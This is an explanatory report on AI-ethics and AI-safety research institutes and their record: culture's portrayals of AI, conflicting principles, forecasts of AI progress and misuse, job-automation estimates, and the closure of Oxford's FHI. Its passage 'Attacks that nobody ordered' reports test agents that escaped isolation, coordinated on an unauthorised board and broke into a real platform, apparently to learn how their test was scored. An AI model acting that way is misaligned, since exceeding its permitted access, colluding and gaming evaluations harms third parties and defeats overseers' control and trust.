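The pattern they described is easy to recognise, but its consequences are much less certain. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, Dihal warned that people who see AI as both white and less fallible than humans might trust it too readily, with dangerous results for people who are not white. Testing that prediction would require experiments.

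Cave and Dihal's examples were mostly Western, as were those of the AI Narratives project. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who is a friend to the boy he lives with, and suggested that Japanese fiction more often treats AI as a friend or tool. CFI followed up with its Global AI Narratives project, and in 2023 Cave and Dihal published *Imagining AI*, a collection of essays on how different countries picture intelligent machines.

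Comparing different cultures' stories about AI helps to correct the assumption that everyone fears a robot uprising. It can also create new stereotypes, because it is easy to choose examples that make two cultures look like opposites. Western audiences also love friendly robots such as R2-D2, and the Royal Society's report praises Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines. Even a real difference between two countries' fiction would not on its own explain a difference in their laws, which also depend on their industries and politics.

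### When principles conflict

CFI's philosophers had a more practical target, the lists of ethical principles that companies, professional bodies and governments were publishing, including FLI's Asilomar list. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues thought the lists were a useful start but doubted that they could guide decisions. They drew much of their argument from medical ethics, where scholars had debated for decades how to apply four principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

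They argued that some principles are so broad that nobody disagrees with them. Politicians of any party can claim to work for the benefit of humanity, for example. Other principles hide disagreement, since people who all favour fairness may mean different things by it. Principles precise enough to guide a decision will eventually conflict with each other.

Their example was a House of Lords committee's 2018 statement that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, but nobody can fully explain how. The committee's rule would keep it out of hospitals, and some patients could die of illnesses it would have caught. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, and the principles "do good" and "be explainable" don't settle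 that.

Whittlestone and colleagues separated true trade-offs from conflicts caused by the limits of current technology. Engineers might find a way to make the diagnostic program both accurate and explainable, in which case research would be better than a compromise. The distinction also matters in a case they mention in passing, in which the Royal Free Hospital in London gave DeepMind patient records for an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. Privacy seemed to conflict with early diagnosis, but much of that conflict was avoidable, because testing the app did not need the roughly 1.6 million records the hospital shared. Britain's data regulator found in 2017 that the hospital had broken the law by sharing them, partly for that reason.

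The paper explains how to find conflicts better than how to settle them. It rejects simple sums of costs and benefits, because numbers can hide judgements about value, and argues that the public should have a say. It otherwise leaves the matter to "a complex political process". A companion report, summarised in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, calls for better evidence on how these technologies affect different groups.

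### Present harms and distant risks

Researchers disagreed over which AI risks to prioritise. One camp studied harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and often regarded superintelligence as a distraction. The other thought that a catastrophe from more advanced AI would dwarf those harms. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the two camps unite around their shared concern for AI's benefit to society, against people who develop AI only for its intellectual interest.

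In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran CFI and CSER, gave people focused on AI's near-term problems and people focused on its long-term effects reasons to read each other's work. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now could affect what happens much later, so people worried about the distant future should care about them. People working on today's problems could in turn use the long-term group's forecasts and contingency plans.

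Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought that the labels themselves caused some of the trouble, because they mixed up four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems
- whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future
- how much uncertainty to accept
- how far to favour the most extreme outcomes

A biased system for awarding benefits uses current technology, but its effects are long-term if it deepens inequality for generations. Researchers could easily overlook such a case if they label work only as "near-term" or "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone placed AI Now among those studying the immediate effects of current systems. GovAI studied the long-term effects of AI at many levels of ability, and CFI covered a wider range than either.

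They also showed how the labels led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Their actual disagreement was about whether the problem was worth working on yet.

This analysis clarified the dispute but could not end it. As Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged, the most extreme risks also tend to be the most uncertain, so a researcher who wants firm evidence and one who wants to prevent the worst outcome will usually choose different projects.

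### Has the split narrowed?

The two camps are now usually called AI ethics and AI safety, and they still work mostly apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. A safety researcher could reach only 17% of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

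They also warned that the link between the two fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was 86% when they assigned the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

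*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified about 3,500 AI safety and AI ethics papers by how they engage with the other field, and put 95.4% in the category of no engagement. Only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems, while 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack. A language model did the classifying, and its first scores agreed only moderately with the authors' own. Many of the 95.4% must be technical papers with no reason to mention the other field, so the figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility.

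There are some signs that AI safety and AI ethics are moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields increasingly study the malicious use of AI. Ethics papers now look at how people trick models into ignoring their safeguards, although safety researchers have done much more of that work. CHAI's Stuart Russell helped start the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in 2025, but Roytburg and Miller observed that its calls for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

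Evidence has also weakened the main complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues judged this claim largely unsupported in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), although their team was hardly neutral, since it included Prunkl and a member of FLI's staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe but no less about current harms. That finding concerns the public, and funders and regulators could respond differently.

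The dispute continues. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses existential risk as "speculative ideology" and quotes AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker in support. The two sides have probably moved a little closer since 2019, mostly in the topics they write about and much less in their choice of co-authors. These studies don't show whether CFI's papers contributed to the change.

### Did the disciplines combine?

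According to Price, all ten of CFI's original projects were interdisciplinary. But each had its own academic leader, and most had their own postdoctoral researchers, so a project on stories and one on trustworthy machine learning could each succeed without the other.

The centre's best-known humanities papers suggest that this is roughly what happened. The paper on principles had four authors, all from CFI. One also belonged to Cambridge's history and philosophy of science department, but none was a machine learning researcher. One of the conflicts it discussed was between making models accurate and making them interpretable, and it cited a technical paper on doing both, co-written by Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's deputy director. The humanities and technical researchers were close enough to read each other's work, but they did not write this paper together. Cave and Dihal's collaboration joined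 philosophy and literature, but involved no computer scientist.

These few prominent papers are not a full count, and other projects involved closer partnerships. CFI's ability tests combined the study of animal minds with machine learning, and neither discipline could have produced them alone. The analysis of film subtitles used a computer to answer a literary scholar's question. In both cases the researchers shared a method as well as a subject, which seems to have mattered more than working in the same building.

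CFI also runs a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society, which began in 2021, and a later full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. Their students study several disciplines, and some already work in industry or government. But a student can learn from a philosopher and an engineer who have never worked together, so the courses are weak evidence that CFI's research combined disciplines.

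The clearest effects outside the university were on policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on the philosophers' study for its strategy, and British officials took some of Cave's advice on what their new data ethics centre should examine. Effects on how companies build AI are much harder to find. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that safety and risk dominated OpenAI's public writing over the past decade, while the word "ethics" remained rare. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted as connecting the two fields, about 30% dealt with moral reasoning and none dealt with making models robust against attack.

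Companies have run into the problem that Whittlestone and colleagues described. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions to determine which ones a model should follow when they conflict. This resembles the advice from Cambridge, but OpenAI could easily have reached the same idea independently, since anyone who writes a long list of rules soon finds that some of them conflict.

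## How well did they foresee the course of AI?

Researchers at these institutes saw several problems early, including conflict between principles, but they and the experts they surveyed were much worse at predicting dates. The two kinds of foresight should be judged separately. Someone who warns of AI-assisted hacking can give useful advice even if they are three years out about its arrival, but getting the decade right doesn't help if they worry about the wrong danger.

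### Malicious uses

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which Cambridge counts among CSER's achievements, grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere. The report covered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mainly argued that AI would lower the cost of attacks. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or spend days studying a rich victim and write a message that seems to come from a friend. The second method works better but takes skilled labour. AI would do much of that labour, and anyone with a copy of the system and enough computing power could run it thousands of times. More people would then be able to attack, and they could target victims who had not been worth the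 effort before.

| Type of security | What Brundage and colleagues expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | More numerous and better-targeted attacks; automatic discovery of software flaws | Sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, mostly of familiar kinds |
| Physical | Small groups attacking with autonomous drones and robots | AI matters in wars between armies; terrorists have made little use of autonomous robots |
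| Political | Fake video and audio, automated propaganda, cheaper mass surveillance | Convincing fakes are common; their effect on elections is hard to measure |

The forecast about digital attacks has held up best. In November 2026 CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Brundage and colleagues had listed this growth of existing threats first among the changes they expected. They had also expected new kinds of attack, which are harder to find in the 2026 reports.

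In one of their invented scenarios, they judged well who would suffer. Large companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and a year or two later criminals use the same methods to write ransomware, which locks people's devices until they pay. Up-to-date computers mostly survive, but old phones and cheap household gadgets don't. The British centre likewise said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

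The timing was less accurate, since the five-year window closed in early 2023, more than three years before the surge. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of attackers using AI, but they also cited a poll at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected it to happen within a year.

The report contains almost no probabilities, so its accuracy can't be scored the way a weather forecaster's can. It uses words such as "expect" and "likely", and presents its scenarios as illustrations, some of which might never become possible. It describes 19 kinds of attack, and a list that long was bound to include some correct predictions. Fake videos had also begun to spread online while the report was being written. The harder prediction was that people would stop treating a recording as proof. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has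 entered the mainstream*, the 2026 AI100 panel concluded that this had happened.

The physical scenarios look weaker as forecasts. In the most vivid one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins the real cleaners at a ministry, recognises the finance minister's face and explodes. The technology for such an attack now exists, but states have used military AI far more than terrorists have.

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations, all general enough that they were unlikely to prove wrong. They said that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, that researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, that the AI field should borrow methods such as red-teaming from computer security, and that more kinds of people should join the discussion.

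Some ideas they offered only as research topics were more useful. One was to let customers use a powerful system through a central provider without giving them a copy, which is how most leading companies now sell their best models. Brundage and colleagues asked how long this control would last as computing became cheaper. In 2026, attackers got round it by using cheap models that anyone can download and by buying access from illicit resellers.

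### Attacks that nobody ordered

The report did not anticipate that AI systems might break into computers without an attacker sending them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

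Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out such events. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI to harm someone else, and referred readers to the separate literature on accidents. Others in the same network were working on that literature, including researchers at CHAI and FHI who studied why a machine might resist control.

Still, the division between misuse and accident now looks too simple. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills partly to find out how much they might help criminals, and the agents used those skills on a real company. Researchers studying only one of these dangers would have missed that testing for one could cause the other.

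### Three reports from AI100

Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first AI100 panel, which reported in 2016 on how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The panel saw no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought that nobody was likely to build machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. It expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon.

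The reassurance that there was no imminent threat was correct in the narrow sense that no such catastrophe followed. The judgement about goals now looks less accurate, since companies sell agents that work towards an objective for hours or days. Self-driving taxis carry passengers in some cities, but people still drive nearly all cars.

The tone had changed by 2021, when the second panel, under Michael Littman of Brown University, wrote that the field's successes had made it urgent to consider the harm AI could do. It named discrimination, disinformation and the belief that technology can solve any problem among the most pressing dangers. These were sensible concerns, and two of them grew worse once anyone could generate text and pictures. But the report would not have led its readers to expect that hundreds of millions of people would soon be using a product like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released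 only 14 months later.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member AI100 panel that reported on 10 November 2026. According to Smith, the panel answered 12 standing questions and compared its answers with those of 2021. It concluded that risks once regarded as pure science fiction were now emerging, and that cybersecurity had become a major concern. It also conceded that few people, including AI100's own earlier panels, had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be.

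The 2026 panel's most debatable finding concerns scaling, which means building better systems by using more data and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reported the panel's view that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models cost too much. The panel expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time to drive the next phase. It also found that AI was "not yet paying its way", because its benefits did not show up in economic statistics or company returns.

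On the day the panel reported, a group of forecasters published evidence that AI progress was speeding up, though anyone who read only the headline might have expected it to slow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

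The two findings are compatible because a shortage of data limits one method of improvement, and developers can still make faster progress by other methods, roughly as the panel expected. METR's estimate also covers a single company and has a wide range. But the panel's constraint on scaling is a poor guide to the overall pace, and the past year's results in mathematics and software show little sign of a slowdown.

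As Constantin noted, the panel itself warned that its findings would already be dated when they reached readers, which is a real problem for a study that reports every five years. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, came out in the same month.

### When experts expected human-level machines

FHI's surveys put numbers on expectations about AI, which the malicious-use report and the early AI100 panels seldom did. The surveys show the views of specialists rather than those of FHI's own staff, but the institute helped to choose the questions and made the answers widely known.

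Müller and Bostrom carried out the first survey, of four groups of experts, in 2012 and 2013, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Three years later, FHI researchers and AI Impacts, a small forecasting organisation, ran a larger one. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 21% replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. GovAI's researchers ran a separate one in 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

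| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by | What counted as human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 2040–2050 | Does most professions as well as a typical person |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Does nearly all economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Same as in 2016 |
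| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Same as in 2016 |

The 2012–13 poll gave an earlier date partly because its definition was easier to meet, so its answers are not directly comparable with the later ones. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used the same definition. The expected date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys, and a few months with these publicly available products apparently changed researchers' expectations more than the previous six years of papers had.

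Some respondents to the 2019 survey had also answered in 2016, and as a group they moved their forecast later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that they expected a surge in progress. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that brought large language models wide attention.

Any single date from these surveys is less certain than it looks. Each respondent gave three estimates, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to them and then averaged everyone's curves. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought human-level AI had a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. The two questions are equivalent, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the first produced an estimate of 17 years until human-level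 AI and the second an estimate of 34.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In the same survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all jobs, so one of these dates must be badly wrong, or the respondents understood the questions differently. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied as undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

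### Particular abilities

The surveys also covered narrower abilities, and many of the forecast dates can now be checked. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. Their forecasts were often wrong, some too early and others too late.

| Milestone | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Within ten years | No robot managed it by 2022 |
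| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Within ten years | ChatGPT could do it by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Within ten years | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score in 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2060 | About 2045 | AI proved several major results in 2026 |
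| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | About 2050 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The publishable-theorems milestone also required the machine to think of the theorems. Much of the celebrated work of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed, so a strict judge might not count the milestone as fully met. Even so, respondents in 2023 thought machines were about two decades away from proving such theorems, and it took three years.

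The respondents' 50% forecasts were too late for every mathematical question in the table, which suggests that they misjudged AI's progress in mathematics as a whole. A single early result would not refute a 50% forecast, because the respondents also gave some chance to earlier dates. Experts remained divided until shortly before the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

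Respondents predicted dates that were too late for abstract thought and too early for housework. A single date for "every task" averages these errors, so it could turn out roughly right only because they offset each other. It also hides what governments most needed to know, that machines would do a mathematician's work before a shop assistant's.

The surveys were more informative about the risks. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey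 in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The samples differ, so these results don't show a clear trend, but worries once associated with FHI are now common in the profession.

### Are 47% of jobs at risk?

Frey and Osborne's estimate became far better known than any of these surveys. Their 2013 working paper, *The Future of Employment*, used a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. The method had four steps:

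1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers looked at 70 occupations and labelled each one as fully automatable or not.
2. They chose nine features that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.
3. A statistical program learned how these features related to the 70 labels, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
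4. They counted everyone who worked in an occupation with a probability above 70%. These workers made up 47% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne estimated only which jobs machines might technically be able to do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They did not predict how many employers would buy the machines or how many new jobs would appear, but people often took their estimate to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear.

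The 70% cut-off also makes the figure easy to misread. If two occupations have a million workers each, one with a 72% probability of automation and the other with 68%, the method counts all of the first million as high-risk and none of the second, though the two are almost equally exposed. The method also treats each occupation as a unit. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that workers with the same job title do different things, and that many of their tasks are hard to automate. They looked at individual workers' tasks and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

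Thirteen years later, the popular version of the claim has failed, because US employers have over 20 million more employees than in 2013. Frey and Osborne's own claim is harder to judge, because their second decade runs until 2033 and nobody can easily observe whether a job could in principle be automated.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations can be checked sooner, and it has serious faults. They gave cashiers a 97% chance of being automatable, but shops still employ millions of them. They gave software developers and writers less than a 5% chance, because such work needs originality. According to Smith, the 2026 AI100 panel said that AI was already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach.

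AI appears to have reduced employment in some fields, especially for beginners. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment had fallen by 19% in the fields that AI affects most. It also lists an article on radiologists, whom the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected computers to replace. AI has changed their work but has not replaced them. Frey and Osborne were right that automation would reach white-collar work and that governments should prepare for it, but their estimate gave little help in deciding which workers would need support first.

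### Have forecasters improved?

Forecasters now make shorter-term predictions and check them sooner, but many still tend to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US organisation that studies prediction, runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI systems.

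Todd (2026) reached a similar result for the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd said he had underestimated it too.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. The respondents were far from typical. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Such views are common among people who work on AI safety. One year's results are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that people who worry about AI habitually exaggerate its progress.

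Long-range forecasts still differ widely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform top experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median answer was 2050. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. AI could reach the panel's milestone well after it can replace research staff. But a gap of 23 years implies that the panel either doubts the 2027 date or thinks automated researchers would take decades to master other jobs.

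## Why did the two Oxford institutes close?

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had broken down by late 2020, when it lost permission to hire staff or raise money, and it never recovered. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. There is no public explanation for its closure.

### From 40 staff to none

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff as well as interns and visitors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million, from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg writes that much of this remained unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because of the freeze.

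The fullest account by an outsider is the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. It relies mainly on former FHI staff, since the chair of the faculty declined to comment. The magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy. A chapter from Ough's later book, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), adds some detail. The main dates match those in FHI's closing statement.

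| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy awards £13.3 million; Chris Timpson becomes chair of the faculty |
| 2019 | FHI has about 40 staff |
| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves; Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's scholars programme, resigns in August |
| June 2022 | Number of staff is back to its 2017 level |
| January 2023 | An old racist email by Bostrom becomes public; Oxford suspends him |
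| August 2023 | Oxford clears Bostrom, who returns to work |
| Late 2023 | Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze was especially damaging because FHI's contracts were short. FHI usually extended only about 30% of them, so it depended on a steady supply of recruits. If all 40 people had been on three-year contracts and 30% had stayed on, FHI would have had 12 people left after three years without hiring, even if Oxford had dismissed nobody. In practice, FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze, but some people also left before their contracts ended.

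Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

### How the friction worked

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, who sent and received the emails, confirmed the number in an online discussion of Sandberg's report. The emails would have taken him about 26 hours at five minutes each.

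Hiring was harder still. FHI wanted people from many disciplines, but faculty members sat on its appointment panels and expected work they could recognise as academic. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. FHI could therefore recruit junior researchers from other fields much more easily than senior ones who might have led them. It was also very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which he says sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups.

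The delays also affected urgent work. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a donor offered to pay. But Oxford would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on software engineers from outside the university, and the expansion never happened.

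The faculty had its own complaints about FHI. Ough reports that it criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These problems were minor, but they made more work for administrators who were already overloaded.

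The faculty and FHI also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. A philosopher who judged FHI by its papers might have wondered why it should take up so much of the faculty's administration.

FHI's ways of coping with Oxford also had drawbacks. It used short contracts because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg thought they also discouraged careerists. In the discussion of his report, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that they put off established academics too, especially those with families, who would not leave a permanent job for a temporary one. FHI also got through its paperwork by overworking people. Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration, sometimes worked 22 hours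 a day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had held a similar job there years earlier, said FHI praised such efforts when it should have fixed the problems that made them necessary.

### Was the bureaucracy to blame?

FHI's closing statement cites "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Both phrases fairly describe the 308 emails and the unspent money, but slow administration alone does not explain why the freeze began when it did or why it applied to FHI. Oxford's procedures were already slow in 2005, and FHI grew under them for 15 years. GPI worked in the same faculty and kept going after the freeze on FHI began.

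Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened after Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. But that year FHI also received its largest grant, opened its two-year programme for young researchers and began paying for doctoral students. Each new person meant more contracts, visas and expense claims for the faculty's office. According to Ough, FHI grew larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A stricter chair and a much heavier workload would have had similar effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

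FHI also accepted some of the blame. Sandberg wrote that it had put too little into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He added that it had made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, because it misjudged how people would take its messages, and that it had kept the informal structure of a small group for too long.

Cotton-Barratt had told Bostrom much the same in his resignation letter of August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter came too late to have caused the freeze, but the habits it described were probably much older. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this had set FHI back by about a year.

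Former colleagues with direct experience still disagree about who was more at fault. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years, thought Bostrom's poor handling of it was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. He said he had partly repaired relations during his time there, which suggests that the conflict was avoidable at that stage. He left long before the freeze, but he was still working with Oxford in 2022 to find a solution for FHI, so he knew something of the later years.

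FHI's neglect of its relationship with the faculty better explains why the faculty lost patience with it and not with GPI. That neglect doesn't justify everything the faculty did. A freeze was a reasonable way to stop an institute from growing faster than its host could manage, but this one lasted more than three years and also blocked fundraising, which Chappell thought extremely unusual. The faculty has never published its side, so the blame can't be divided more exactly.

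### The email and effective altruism

Press coverage of the closure drew attention to other causes. The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* presented FHI as dedicated to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority, and to other ideas popular in Silicon Valley, such as effective altruism. That movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lost his reputation in November 2022, when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

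Two months later, Bostrom released an email he had sent to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He released it, with an apology, after learning that a critic had found it and was likely to publish it. He repudiated the email but declined to say whether genes contributed to differences between groups, saying it was not his field. Many readers, including some of his own staff, thought the apology made matters worse. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

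The freeze began about two years before either scandal, so neither can have caused it. By the time the email appeared, FHI had lost GovAI, its scholars programme and most of its junior researchers. Someone Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI before the email surfaced wrote in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional".

The scandals could still have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked whether the email had played a part, the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but a university would have little reason to admit that it had.

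The clearest harm from the email was that FHI spent about seven months of its last year and a half without anyone who could negotiate for it. While Bostrom was suspended, he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Soon after the suspension began, his staff asked the university what would happen to them, but it refused to discuss the matter with anyone except the director.

Later events also count against the idea that Oxford was cutting its ties with effective altruism. The university kept GPI open for 15 months after FHI closed, although GPI was at least as close to the movement as FHI. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism and had been FHI's largest funder, awarded Oxford several million pounds for new work on AI governance.

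### What Oxford has said

Oxford gave no public reason. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. Ough sent Oxford a detailed list of questions and received the same statement.

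According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. That would have been a good reason to limit FHI's growth in 2020, but it is a less convincing reason to close it in 2024, when FHI had only a fraction of its former staff and needed far less administration. Perhaps the faculty no longer wanted to deal with FHI, whatever its size.

There were several plans to save FHI. Bostrom might have kept control of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI might have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the Faculty of Physics, or left the university as GovAI had done. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford, and the talks with the physicists failed. Some suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the move to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this. Bostrom has since said that he should have "pulled the plug" himself in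 2019 or 2020. If he had moved FHI out of Oxford then, he would have had about 40 staff and, if the funder had agreed to transfer it, perhaps most of a £13.3 million grant.

### FHI's advice to successors

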